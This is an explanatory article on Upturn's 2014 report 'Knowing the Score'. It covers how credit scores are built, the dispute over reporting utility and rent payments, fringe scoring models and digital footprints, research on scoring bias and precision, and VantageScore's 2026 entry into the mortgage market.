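# "Knowing the Score": Upturn's 2014 report on credit scoring and alternative data

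## The 2014 report and how credit scores work

A credit score is a number that ranks a person's risk of failing to repay. American lenders use it, sometimes alone, to decide whether to lend and on what terms. *Knowing the Score* (Robinson and Yu, 2014) described how this system was changing as companies found new kinds of data to add to it and new buyers for the data it already held.

"Knowing the Score" came from Robinson + Yu, David Robinson and Harlan Yu's firm, which later became Upturn. Upturn's website credits Aaron Rieke with the report. The Ford Foundation supported the work. Its intended readers were financial inclusion advocates, who try to widen access to bank accounts and affordable loans. Many of the people these advocates try to help have no credit score, and mainstream lenders often turn such applicants away, which leaves them with pawnshops and payday loans.

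"Knowing the Score" made three recommendations. It said advocates should seriously consider pressing for regular bill payments to be included in credit files. They should be cautious about scores built from unconventional data, such as social media contacts, because nobody had publicly shown that these scores were accurate or fair. Regulators should more closely examine online marketing that draws on credit records, since outsiders had no good way to measure it. The advice on lending is based on a comparison with the ordinary credit score, which Robinson and Yu regarded as tested and sound.

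### How a score is built

Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect borrowing and repayment records from banks, card issuers and other lenders. Score developers, the best known of which is the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), take a snapshot of these records for a large group of borrowers and a second snapshot for the same people, typically two years later. They then look for traits in the first snapshot that are associated with default by the second.

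Suppose a developer follows 1,000 borrowers and considers only how much of their available credit they were using and whether they had recently paid late. Every number in this table is invented.

| Borrowers at the first snapshot | People | Defaults within two years | Default rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low use of credit, no late payment | 550 | 20 | 3.6% | 760 |
| High use of credit, no late payment | 300 | 40 | 13.3% | 680 |
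| Low use of credit, a late payment | 50 | 10 | 20% | 650 |
| High use of credit, a late payment | 100 | 40 | 40% | 590 |

A new applicant who uses most of her credit but has never paid late gets a score of 680, because about 13% of the 300 earlier borrowers with the same two traits defaulted. The score summarizes their outcomes, so it predicts hers only to the extent that she resembles them.

Real models use more traits, and their owners keep the formulas secret. Federal Reserve economists built a model for the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) and made its design public. They started with 312 characteristics of a credit record and kept the 19 that best predicted default. They also split borrowers into three groups, each with its own scorecard: people with few accounts, people with clean records, and people with a serious delinquency, a debt in collection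 or an adverse public record.

FICO's main score predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. The company publishes the approximate weight of each factor: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. Robinson and Yu cite an estimate that FICO's traditional scores made up more than 90% of the scores sold to firms for credit decisions in 2010.

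All five ingredients require a record of borrowing. To receive a FICO score, a file must contain at least one account that is at least six months old and at least one that a creditor has reported on within the past six months. Someone who has paid rent and electricity on time for ten years but has never borrowed may have no file at all, which the industry calls a "no-hit". A student who got a first credit card four months ago has a "thin file". A retiree who paid off every loan and closed every card last year has a long history, but it is stale, so the retiree gets no score either.

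FICO reported that about 15% of credit files contained too little information to score. Maas (2008), in *Credit scoring and the credit-underserved population*, listed estimates of the wider underserved population that ranged from 35 million to 70 million adults, depending on the definition. The highest estimate, which Robinson and Yu also used, includes people whose finances would justify a better score than the one they have.

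Newer data suggest that lacking a credit file is now the smaller part of the problem. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 91% of people in its census data had a credit file, including 94% of Black Americans. Most of these files also yielded a VantageScore, the bureaus' joint competitor to the FICO score. Fewer would yield a FICO score, because VantageScore does not apply FICO's six-month rules.

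### Kinds of data and the law

Robinson and Yu sorted the data that lenders use into three kinds. Baseline credit data, such as card payments, mortgage payments and balances, is what the national bureaus normally receive in full, both positive and negative. Mainstream alternative data is similar but does not normally reach the bureaus in full. It consists of payment records that come at regular intervals from a business that deals directly with the consumer, such as a utility or a phone company. Fringe alternative data is everything else lenders use, from criminal convictions to a person's number of friends on a social network.

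The distinction between baseline and mainstream alternative data therefore depends on which payments companies routinely report. A lender learns much the same thing from a phone bill paid on time as from a card bill paid on time, but only the card bill is baseline data. If every phone company began to report every payment, phone bills would become baseline data too, without revealing anything more about the customer. Whether data counts as fringe depends instead on how closely it resembles a payment record. This helps explain why the report viewed bill payments more favorably than fringe data. Robinson and Yu were proposing to complete a kind of record that lenders already knew how to use.

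Two federal laws govern most of this. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires credit bureaus and similar companies to take reasonable steps to keep their reports accurate, and it lets consumers see their files and dispute errors. It also allows bureaus to release reports only for certain purposes, which do not include general marketing. The act may not cover a lender that relies only on information it gathers directly from the applicant.

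Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 in response to lenders who demanded male cosigners from creditworthy single women. The act first barred discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally bars scoring models from using these traits, with a limited exception for age.

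### The Federal Reserve's test

Robinson and Yu relied on a 2007 Federal Reserve study for evidence that ordinary credit scores worked. Congress had ordered the study in 2003, amid concern that scoring might harm minorities. Research on the question was scarce because credit files do not record race, and the law generally forbids lenders from asking about it except on mortgage applications.

The Federal Reserve got around this by combining two sources. TransUnion supplied the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people from June 2003 and December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied the same people's race, sex and national origin. The economists could then compare each person's starting score with whether they defaulted over the next 18 months.

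Within every demographic group, people with higher scores defaulted less. The economists also tested whether any variable in their model was useful only because it was a proxy for race. They re-estimated the model on people of a single race, among whom such a variable would no longer help predict default, and the scores barely changed. Length of credit history was partly a proxy for age, but it also predicted default independently of age.

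Robinson and Yu concluded that industry-standard scores had received "a clean bill of health", but the study supports a narrower claim. It covered two commercial scores, TransUnion's TransRisk and VantageScore, and the economists' own model, but not FICO, the score that dominated the market. The findings may well apply to FICO too, but this is an inference from the economists' judgment that their model predicted about as well as other general-purpose models.

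The report also simplified the results on race. Robinson and Yu wrote that scores do not overestimate the risk of minority borrowers and probably underestimate it slightly. This was true of Black borrowers, who defaulted more often than other people with the same scores, but scores overestimated the risk of Asian borrowers and recent immigrants. The economists attributed the result for immigrants to their short American credit histories, which make them look like young people, who default more often. They suggested that data on rent and other recurring bills might give a fuller picture.

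A more serious error concerns the size of the racial gap. Robinson and Yu write that, under certain models, the study found African Americans' scores to be "approximately half" those of non-Hispanic whites. The average TransRisk scores were 25.6 and 54.0, but the Federal Reserve had converted all scores to ranks from 1 to 100, with 50 as the middle of the population. The average Black borrower thus stood near the 26th percentile and the average white borrower near the 54th. The gap looks much smaller in proportion on the familiar scale from 300 to 850. Bakker and colleagues found average VantageScores in 2020 of 621 for Black Americans, 670 for Hispanic Americans and 719 for white Americans, which puts the Black average about 14% below the white one.

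That is still enough to change what a person can borrow. The median Black score was 604, at the edge of what lenders call subprime, while the median white score was 743, well within the prime range. More than half of the Black-white gap in the Federal Reserve's data disappeared after the economists controlled for age, sex, marital status and neighborhood characteristics, including a local estimate of income. They had no data on individuals' wealth or employment, which might have explained more of the gap.

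The evidence on access to credit was thinner than the evidence on accuracy. The Federal Reserve judged that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get for the population as a whole. Inclusion advocates care about whether the groups with the least access gained the most, and the Fed's survey data gave no clear sign that they had.

### Average bias and noise

A credit score can work badly for a group in two ways. Members of the group may default more or less often, on average, than other people with the same score. Even if the score is right on average for the group, it may do a poor job of distinguishing members who are likely to default from those who are not.

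In another example with invented numbers, two groups each have 100 applicants, 20 of whom will default. The first group's credit files have enough information to separate 50 people with a 5% risk of default from 50 with a 35% risk. The second group's files are too thin to distinguish between applicants, so everyone is rated a 20% risk. Both forecasts are correct on average, but a lender that accepts risks of up to 10% will approve half of the first group and nobody in the second.

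Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for this second problem among mortgage applicants, using TransUnion records on 50 million people and an earlier version of VantageScore. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the study used applicants' repayment of other debts, such as car loans. It measured precision by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a borrower who goes on to default had a worse score than one who goes on to repay. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. The AUC was about 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and about 9% lower for low-income applicants. In a separate model of how lenders decide, the random error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

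Blattner and Nelson mostly blame credit files for the difference in scoring accuracy between groups. Training a separate model for each group or giving minority borrowers more weight barely narrowed the difference. Differences in the files, such as fewer loans and shorter histories, accounted for roughly half of it. They estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by up to half.

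Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, were more optimistic about better models. They trained a machine-learning model on Experian records, using the same kind of information that ordinary scores use, and compared its rankings with those of a widely used score. When they sorted borrowers into the industry's five risk tiers, the model and the score put 41% of people in different tiers. Among "near prime" borrowers, just below the prime tier, the share was 70%.

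Albanesi and Vamossy call these people misclassified, a label that assumes their own model is right and includes people who fall just across a tier boundary. Later defaults suggest that much of the disagreement reflected real differences in risk. Among borrowers with subprime scores, whom a lender looking only at the score's tier would have treated alike, 44% defaulted within two years. The rate was 17% for those the model moved up to near prime and 92% for those it moved down to the lowest tier.

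The new model helped most where the old score was weakest. For people in the bottom fifth of incomes, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.86, compared with a rise from 0.87 to 0.91 for everyone else. For minority borrowers, it rose from 0.80 to 0.88. That closed a little over half of their gap with other borrowers, so the disagreement with Blattner and Nelson is partly about degree. The racial result is less certain than the income result because Albanesi and Vamossy had to infer minority status from ZIP codes. In a smaller sample of mortgage holders whose race they knew, Black and Hispanic borrowers ranked slightly lower under the new model than under the old score.

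In 2022, VantageScore's own researchers used ZIP codes in place of each person's race and found no racial bias in the company's latest score. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result, then showed that it came mainly from the use of ZIP codes. When they used individual records instead, the earlier finding about Black borrowers returned. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white and 39% of Asian borrowers. Blattner and Nelson had found no average bias of this kind, possibly in part because they studied only mortgage applicants, who have better credit than the general population.

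The same research also compared people who had never missed a payment and went on to miss none. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich 2026) reports that, among them, Black 25-year-olds scored on average more than 30 points below white ones. This is compatible with the evidence that seems to show scores favoring Black borrowers. If a score is right on average for every group, a group with more defaults must get lower scores overall. Because no score can predict exactly who will default, some people in that group who will repay everything also get lower scores. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg has shown that, while default rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can both mean the same risk for every group and give reliable borrowers the same average score in every group. Adjusting scores so that 650 meant the same risk for everyone would lower the scores of reliable Black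 borrowers further.

Better information about individuals is the one change that eases both problems, and recent evidence supports the 2014 report's interest in what credit files leave out. Bakker and colleagues saw broadly similar patterns when they replaced VantageScore with their own predictions, which suggests that the patterns come more from the contents of the files than from one company's formula. They also found that the gaps open early, and that young adults' first serious delinquencies came most often from unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to collection agencies.

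## Rent, utility and phone bills as credit data

Utilities and phone companies pass seriously overdue accounts to collection agencies, which report them to the credit bureaus, so an unpaid electricity bill can damage a household's credit record. Most of these companies don't report on-time payments, so paying the bill on time usually doesn't improve the record. Under full reporting, the company would report every payment to the bureaus, whether on time or late. Robinson and Yu used utility bills as their main example of mainstream alternative data because the idea was so controversial.

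### The dispute over utility bills

In 2006 the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a non-profit think tank, and the Brookings Institution published a study of full reporting. It used TransUnion files that already contained fully reported utility or phone accounts, and compared people's scores with and without those accounts. *A New Pathway to Financial Inclusion*, a PERC follow-up by Turner, Walker and colleagues (2012), gave more of the results. In the utility sample, 11% of people got a score only because of the added bills. Among people with thin files, which PERC defined as fewer than three accounts, the share was 60%. The data also increased the number of applicants a lender could accept, and the percentage increase was about two and a half times as large for Black applicants as for white applicants.

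In 2009, the National Consumer Law Center, which works on behalf of low-income people, published a paper opposing full reporting. It argued that utilities favored the practice because customers who feared for their credit scores would pay the utility before anyone else. It also warned of a conflict with state laws that stop companies from cutting off gas or electricity when customers fall behind.

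Suppose a family in a cold state falls two months behind on its heating bill in February and catches up by June. State law may prevent the utility from shutting off the heat, and at present the debt will probably never be reported to the credit bureaus. With full reporting, the late payments could appear in the family's credit file. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments in Response to Request for Information Regarding Use of Alternative Data* (2017), a joint filing with other consumer groups, cited FICO data indicating that a single payment 30 days late could take 90 to 110 points off a score of 780, or 60 to 80 points off a score of 680. The family would still have its legal protection, but using it could lower its credit score.

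The number of families this would affect is disputed. PERC had estimated that fewer than 3% of people earning $50,000 or less were 60 days late on a utility bill even once in a year. The consumer groups responded with figures from utilities and their regulators. In March 2017, 6.6% of Pacific Gas and Electric's general residential customers were more than 60 days behind, as were 17.1% of its low-income customers. At Eversource, a Massachusetts electricity company, 36.4% of low-income customers were that far behind in May 2016.

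These figures are not directly comparable with PERC's. Customers in energy assistance programs are poorer as a group than people earning up to $50,000, and some of those in arrears may owe too little for a company to report. Still, the Pacific Gas and Electric figure for general customers in one month is more than twice PERC's figure for lower earners over a year. PERC could also study only the customers of companies that had already chosen to report. Late payments would probably be more common under universal reporting than PERC estimated.

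### What the 2012 study counted

PERC repeated its research after the Great Recession, partly because critics had argued that results from the boom years no longer applied. TransUnion and Experian each supplied more than four million files with at least one fully reported utility or phone account. Acxiom, a data broker, added information on income and race. The two bureaus, the Annie E. Casey Foundation and the Ashoka Foundation helped pay for the study. Both bureaus stood to gain from fuller credit files and were co-owners of VantageScore, the score PERC used to measure the results.

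Turner and colleagues calculated each person's VantageScore with and without the bills in 2009, then checked who fell at least 90 days behind on an account over the next year. Robinson and Yu emphasized that more than 80% of the previously unscorable thin files became scorable, and that 64% of all people with thin files rose by at least one credit tier.

In the first result, 83 of every 100 thin files had no score without the bills, and 74 of those 83 gained one when PERC added the bills. The second result depends on the tier assigned to people who had no score before. VantageScore's tiers at the time were A, B, C, D and F, from best to worst. Turner and colleagues put everyone without a score in tier F, because lenders usually treat an unknown applicant as a high risk. Anyone whose first score fell in tier D or better therefore counted as having risen.

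They also tried counting a missing score as a D. The share of thin-file people who moved up then fell from 64% to 44%, and the share who moved down grew from 1% to 16%. Together, the published percentages imply roughly the following breakdown, though rounding makes some totals differ by a point.

| Effect of adding the bills | People per 100 thin files | If no score counts as F | If no score counts as D |
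|---|---|---|---|
| Still no score | 9 | No change | No change |
| First score is an F | 15 | No change | Fall |
| First score is a D | 20 | Rise | No change |
| First score is a C or better | 39 | Rise | Rise |
| Already had a score and rose a tier | 4 | Rise | Rise |
| Already had a score and stayed in the same tier | 12 | No change | No change |
| Already had a score and fell a tier | 1 | Fall | Fall |

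Nearly everyone in the 64% had no score before, and about a third of them reached only a D. Robinson and Yu wrote that these people would be treated better than when they had no score, but the study assumed this and did not test it with lenders. Among thin-file people who already had scores, 25% rose a tier and 6% fell. The consumer groups, however, used PERC's own data to show that 55% of all the people in the sample who gained a score, including some with thicker files, received a D or an F, which the groups described as probably subprime.

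Turner and colleagues replied to this kind of objection by claiming that a low score is always better than none. That is plausible for someone applying to a bank, which would probably reject an applicant without a score anyway, but less plausible elsewhere. The National Consumer Law Center and its allies noted that some states require insurers to treat people without a score at least as well as people with an average one. They also warned that a low score could make people easier for predatory lenders to find.

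The study's stronger evidence is about prediction. Turner and colleagues observed that adding 30 points to everyone's score would not help anyone, because lenders would still rank applicants in the same order. To test whether including the bills improved the ranking, they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. At any cutoff score, a lender accepts some share of the people who will repay and some share of those who will not. The statistic is the largest gap between these two shares. If the gap is largest at a cutoff where the lender accepts 85% of the first group and 20% of the second, the statistic is 0.65.

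Adding the bills raised this measure by only 2.4% among all people who already had scores, but by 15.7% among those with thin files. Bill payments therefore helped predict risk, especially for people about whom lenders had little other information. This fits Blattner and Nelson's later finding that sparse files make scores less precise.

Turner and colleagues then estimated how many more people a lender could accept without taking on more risk. A lender that tolerates a 3% delinquency rate could accept 58.1% of the sample if the credit data included the bills and 53.7% if it didn't, an increase of about 8%. The increase was 21% for people with household incomes below $20,000, and 17% for renters, compared with 7% for homeowners. These figures come from simulations that treat people without scores as rejected and assume that lenders use a score that includes bills.

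Even in PERC's results, full reporting lowered scores for 16% of people in households with incomes below $20,000. Scores rose for 37%, and another 15% gained a score for the first time. The National Consumer Law Center was right that a substantial minority of poor households would be worse off, at least on paper, but PERC's data suggest that more would gain.

### The 2014 report's conditions

Robinson and Yu sided with PERC, with reservations. They accepted that fuller reporting would hurt some people, but thought the existing system also caused harm and that the benefits of a careful change would probably outweigh the risks.

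Robinson and Yu wanted lenders to use the new data only where public evidence showed that it predicted risk accurately and consistently across legally protected groups. The industry would have to provide data and research that others could reproduce. PERC's studies did not meet this standard because the credit files behind them were proprietary, as Robinson and Yu themselves complained. This made their endorsement less firm than it first appears, since they were asking advocates to consider supporting a change whose main evidence outsiders could not check.

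They also wanted lawmakers to update consumer protection laws at the same time. The report repeated several of PERC's ideas for gentler reporting. Companies could report a payment as late only after 60 days, leave out small balances on closed accounts, and avoid identifying customers who receive subsidies or are on payment plans. Among the utilities reporting to one of the bureaus in PERC's study, 67% already waited 60 days before reporting delinquencies, while 25% waited 30 days and 9% waited 90 days.

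A 60-day rule would protect a family that pays its February bill in March, but not one that waits until June. Utilities could also choose whether to follow the rule unless a law required it, which is one reason Robinson and Yu tied new reporting to legal reform.

Bill payments in a credit file can affect hiring and insurance as well as loans. Nearly half of employers reportedly checked job applicants' credit histories at the time, and insurers used credit scores to set rates. Robinson and Yu found these uses "deeply concerning" and warned that new data must not cause disproportionate harm outside lending. But they proposed no specific restriction and left hiring and insurance for separate study and advocacy.

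### From bills to bank accounts

In February 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, asked for evidence on alternative data in its *Request for Information Regarding Use of Alternative Data and Modeling Techniques* (2017) and held an accompanying public hearing on people without credit scores. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Field Hearing on Alternative Data* (2017), the agency estimated that 26 million Americans had no credit history and another 19 million had too little history for a score.

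The combined figure of 45 million comes from a 2015 CFPB study, so it is a poor guide to today's number. It also depends on which credit score you use.

Upturn responded to the request together with the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Americans for Financial Reform. Their *Comments to the CFPB on Alternative Credit Data* favored information that best predicts both the likelihood and the ability to repay, and that is least likely to raise concerns about discrimination. A record of paid bills shows that someone has met past obligations, but not whether they have enough money left over to repay a new loan. A bank account can show both income and spending.

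Upturn explicitly supported this kind of data in July 2019, when Aaron Rieke told a congressional task force that bank account records were promising if people gave express permission to share them (Rieke 2019, *Testimony of Aaron Rieke*). Rieke argued that lenders should look at an applicant's overall finances, not at details such as where the person shops.

The 2014 report mentioned checking account data only as an input to FICO's Expansion Score, which it classed as a fringe model. The data itself was not necessarily fringe, because the report applied that label to any model that used some fringe data, and the Expansion Score also used phone bills and membership club records. Robinson and Yu did not single out bank accounts as a promising source, though Rieke did in 2019.

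Rieke's position was close to the 2014 report's. Rieke thought that many kinds of bill payment helped predict whether people would repay loans, and cited a study in which adding rent records could have raised scores for 76% of the New York City tenants studied. Like the report, Rieke set conditions on reporting, which should not undermine shut-off protections or penalize tenants who legally withhold rent because of poor housing. Rieke went further than the report on hiring and other uses outside lending, urging Congress and the industry to look for ways to restrict alternative data to lending decisions.

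The testimony also indicates that public evidence on alternative data had advanced little, since Rieke knew of no study comparable to the Federal Reserve's 2007 test of ordinary credit scores. In the same year, the research organization FinRegLab published what it describes as the first major public evaluation of lending based on bank account data that customers had agreed to share. Upturn therefore endorsed that kind of data when independent testing of it was only beginning.

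Chi Chi Wu, an attorney at the National Consumer Law Center, testified at the same hearing (*Testimony of Chi Chi Wu*, 2019). She agreed with Rieke that rent and bank account data were promising, but opposed monthly reporting by gas and electricity companies unless customers had a choice. Rieke had asked only that the use of utility bills not weaken existing protections. Wu saw consent as the main safeguard because customers could decline if reporting their bills would hurt them.

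Bank account data offered a way around the old dispute over utility reporting. Wu pointed to Experian Boost, which looks for utility payments in the bank accounts of people who sign up, so they can get credit for paying the electricity bill without the electricity company reporting anything. Wu also preferred "second chance" scores for people without ordinary scores, because adding the same data to everyone's file could harm some of the nearly 200 million people who already had a score.

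Wu wanted lenders to ask for consent in a separate document, use the bank data for one purpose only, and lose access once they had made their decision. Wu also argued that people with good credit files should not have to share their bank records at all, fearing that lenders would otherwise start demanding them from everyone, leaving people little of the choice that made the idea attractive. Bank records also could not help the 14 million people who, by Wu's figures, had no bank account.

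### VantageScore enters the mortgage market

Bill payments can help a borrower only if they reach the credit file and the lender uses a score that counts them. In 2014 Robinson and Yu gave VantageScore as an example of such a score, because it could include any rent and utility payments in a borrower's file. But mortgage lenders had little reason to use it, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and package them into securities, had required FICO scores since 1995.

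That changed on May 1, 2026, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting loans scored with VantageScore 4.0 in a trial limited to 50 lenders. On September 4 their regulator, Bill Pulte of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, told them to accept the score from all lenders. *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026) reported that the score had been used for more than 9% of the mortgages the two companies had securitized since the trial began.

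A few large lenders accounted for much of the early growth. On August 14, more than 30% of the loans that United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket Mortgage each sent to the two companies used the new score, according to *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* (Finkelstein, 2026). In September, 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore, according to *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). By late November, VantageScore's share of the mortgage securitization market had passed 20%, according to *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). The September figure may be higher partly because not every application becomes a loan, and a lender that obtains a VantageScore may still use FICO to price the loan.

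Some in the industry doubt that the change will be quick. *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) reported in October that an industry veteran of 44 years expected the new score to take a long time to become standard. Investors also need to know what the scores mean, and in June firms in the securities market were still working out how VantageScore compared with the older FICO score and setting temporary rating policies until they had more data (Sinnock, 2026, *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores*).

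The two scores can put the same person in different price brackets. Sinnock (2026) reported in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had unified their pricing for loans with either score by late September. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage told a trade publication that a borrower who moved to a better bracket might save half a percentage point in fees, which is $1,500 on a $300,000 loan. That saving benefits the borrower, but it does not prove that the new score is more accurate. If lenders can choose whichever score is higher, some loans will get better prices without being any safer, much as in PERC's example of adding 30 points to everyone's score.

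It is also unclear how much of VantageScore's wider reach comes from bills. One unsourced report says the score covers about 33 million more adults than FICO's, an estimated 24 million of whom have stale files, meaning files with no recent activity. If these figures are right, most of the newly covered people get a score because VantageScore uses older records, rather than because it counts their rent or electricity payments.

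Few credit files contained such payments. Turner and colleagues put the share of consumers with fully reported utility or phone accounts at about 2% in 2012. Rent made up less than 1% of the data reported to the bureaus in 2017, according to a FICO figure that Wu cited. Most landlords had little incentive to report, and those with only one or two units might find it cumbersome. VantageScore can count rent, but this doesn't help a tenant whose landlord reports nothing, unless the payments reach the lender some other way, such as through bank account data the tenant shares.

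## Credit scores built from unconventional data

Some people have few bills in their own names, so a lender would learn little about them even from full reporting. By 2014 some companies were scoring such applicants with information nothing like a payment record. Robinson and Yu called the resulting models fringe models, while the industry preferred "alternative credit decisioning tools".

### What went into the models

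RiskView, a product of the data company LexisNexis, predicted the chance of default within 18 months. Its inputs included property deeds, tax records, criminal history, past addresses and professional licenses. Six of the ten largest credit card issuers reportedly used it in 2007, but Robinson and Yu could not find out how many still did by 2014.

Startups went further in using unconventional data. ZestFinance, which sold its analysis to payday lenders and others, advertised thousands of variables, including how quickly an applicant scrolled through the terms of service. LendUp, which made its own loans, also tracked scrolling, on the theory that people who go straight to a large loan without reading anything are bad risks. Earnest lent based on earning potential and looked at applicants' jobs, salaries, education and savings, most of which a loan officer might also have asked about.

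Robinson and Yu's list of fringe models does not always follow their own definitions, as a selection from it shows.

| Product | Main inputs listed in 2014 | Kind of data under the report's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis RiskView | Property, criminal and license records | Mostly fringe |
| LendUp | Credit reports, social network data, scrolling speed | Baseline and fringe |
| Earnest | Job, salary, education, savings, card information | Mostly fringe |
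| Equifax Decision 360 | Phone and utility payments, income, employment, property | Mainstream and fringe |
| Experian Income Insight | Rent payments, public records | Mainstream, plus baseline or fringe depending on the record |
| TransUnion CreditVision | Balances, credit limits, overdue amounts, payments | Baseline |

The clearest mistake was classing CreditVision as a fringe model. Its new feature was tracking changes in ordinary credit data over as many as 82 months. Robinson and Yu noted that VantageScore might also use trends over time, yet they classed it as mainstream. Their warning about fringe models therefore covered some products that raised few of the concerns behind the warning.

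### Early claims and bad data

Companies that sold or used these models had run hundreds of tests but kept most of the results private. The main public study, by the Center for Financial Services Innovation in 2007, found that the large companies' products ranked borrowers by risk reasonably well, but it left many questions unanswered. Six years later, a paper that LexisNexis had commissioned still relied on that study.

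ZestFinance claimed that its model was a 40% improvement on the best score in the industry. Robinson and Yu objected that nobody outside the company knew how well that best score worked for the people ZestFinance was trying to assess. Suppose the claim meant that the model's advantage over random guessing was 40% larger, as measured by the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. If the old score had an AUC of 0.75, the new one would have 0.85, a large gain. If the old score had an AUC of 0.55, the new one would have 0.57, still little better than guessing. Payday borrowers are probably closer to the second case, because ordinary scores predict less well for people with low incomes.

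A model also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. Yu, McLaughlin and Levy (2014) investigated this in *Big Data* for the National Consumer Law Center. (The lead author is Persis Yu, not Harlan Yu of Robinson + Yu.) Fifteen of the center's employees requested their own files from four data brokers and checked them for mistakes. One of the brokers, eBureau, sold scores for judging credit risk and promoted its ability to estimate income. It had the wrong income for seven of the fifteen, nearly doubling one person's salary and halving another's, and the wrong level of education for eleven.

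Fifteen colleagues at one organization are not a representative sample, and the two brokers with the most errors, Intelius and Spokeo, told customers not to use their data for credit decisions. The eBureau results are more relevant, and they look bad even compared with ordinary credit files, in which a Federal Trade Commission study confirmed material errors for 21% of consumers. The exercise could not show whether a score built on such data would predict default, since even a rough estimate of income may be better than none. But an error matters a great deal to a person whose salary is listed at half the true figure, especially if she never learns that the file exists.

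Yu and colleagues also found that lenders using the new data still charged high rates. At the end of 2013, LendUp's loans carried annual rates of roughly 200% to 750%, and Spotloan, a ZestFinance product, charged 390%.

ZestFinance later became Zest AI and sold underwriting software to banks and credit unions. The CFPB accused LendUp of misleading repeat customers by promising them access to cheaper loans, and a settlement in December 2021 barred the company from making new loans. The case concerned how LendUp treated its borrowers, not whether scrolling speed predicts default.

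### Digital footprints

A German study, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), provided better evidence. It covered 270,399 purchases from an online furniture store between October 2015 and December 2016. The store shipped goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was in effect a small loan. For orders above €100, the store bought a score from a credit bureau.

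The researchers compared that score with ten facts that any website can collect when someone visits or registers. These included the type of device, its operating system, the time of day, the email provider and whether the customer mistyped the email address. Several were strongly related to default. Customers who arrived from a price comparison site were about half as likely to default as those who clicked on a search engine advertisement. The difference in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as that between customers with a median bureau score and those at the 80th percentile.

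| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Bureau score alone | 0.683 |
| Digital footprint alone | 0.696 |
| Both together | 0.736 |

The combination did best because the two sources overlapped very little, with a correlation of about 10%. The footprint also worked about as well for customers without a bureau score as for those with one. In tests on purchases the model had not seen, the AUCs were 0.688 and 0.683. This is the result most favorable to fringe data, since customers without a bureau score are the people ordinary scores leave out.

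These results don't show that an American bank could replace FICO scores with data such as phone models. The store had already turned away customers whose predicted default rate exceeded 10%, so the comparison covers only the customers it accepted. Paying a furniture bill within two weeks is also a different commitment from repaying a five-year loan. Berg and colleagues partly addressed this second limitation by showing that digital footprints predicted later changes in people's bureau scores. They originally wrote that the footprint equaled or exceeded the bureau score, but in the journal version (2020) they say only that it matched the score.

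The study did not settle whether this kind of scoring is fair. Berg and colleagues thought that device type helped predict default partly because it indicated income, and they expected regulators to ask whether digital footprints were also proxies for traits that lenders are barred from using. They also warned that people might start to monitor their online behavior for fear of how a lender would judge it.

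More recent research from Mexico reached a similar finding about prediction. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, reports that transactions on a delivery app predicted creditworthiness among people without credit records. But it also notes that online lenders still lend mainly to people with credit records and judge them by conventional bureau scores.

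### The "invisible primes"

The most detailed American evidence concerns Upstart, an online platform for personal loans whose model uses education and work history. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) analyzes about 770,000 Upstart loans made between 2014 and early 2021. Upstart supplied the data and employed Carmichael, though the researchers say their agreement with the company protected their independence.

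Unlike most researchers, they had a record of what a conventional lender might have done with the same applicants. Upstart had developed a "traditional" model in coordination with the CFPB for regulatory reporting. It used more than 1,400 variables from credit reports, along with income and loan amount, but not education, occupation or type of device. The researchers added the omitted variables to the traditional model and compared the result with Upstart's own more complex model, which let them separate the effect of new data from the effect of better mathematics.

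The traditional model had an AUC of 0.60. Adding the extra variables raised it to 0.64, and Upstart's model reached 0.66, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the added data. Education was the most important of the unconventional variables. With credit report information held constant, it could change the predicted chance of default by as much as 4.2 percentage points, compared with an average prediction of 22%.

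None of these AUCs is high, partly because the test covers only people who received loans, whose risks vary less than those of the general population. This selection may also make ordinary credit scores look worse than they are. Upstart lent to someone with a score of 620 only if other information was reassuring, but it needed less reassurance to lend to someone with a score of 700. This alone would narrow the difference in their default rates. Di Maggio and colleagues report that their findings also hold among rejected applicants, which reduces the concern but may not remove it.

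The published version of *Invisible Primes* estimates that Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. People with thin credit files and low scores but a low risk of default benefited most. Upstart automatically rejected anyone whose debt payments exceeded half of their income, and the researchers used this limit to test whether the loans helped borrowers. Applicants just below the limit resembled those just above it, but some of those below it got loans. In the 2022 version, those who did were less likely to default on their credit cards over the next year and more likely to take out a first mortgage.

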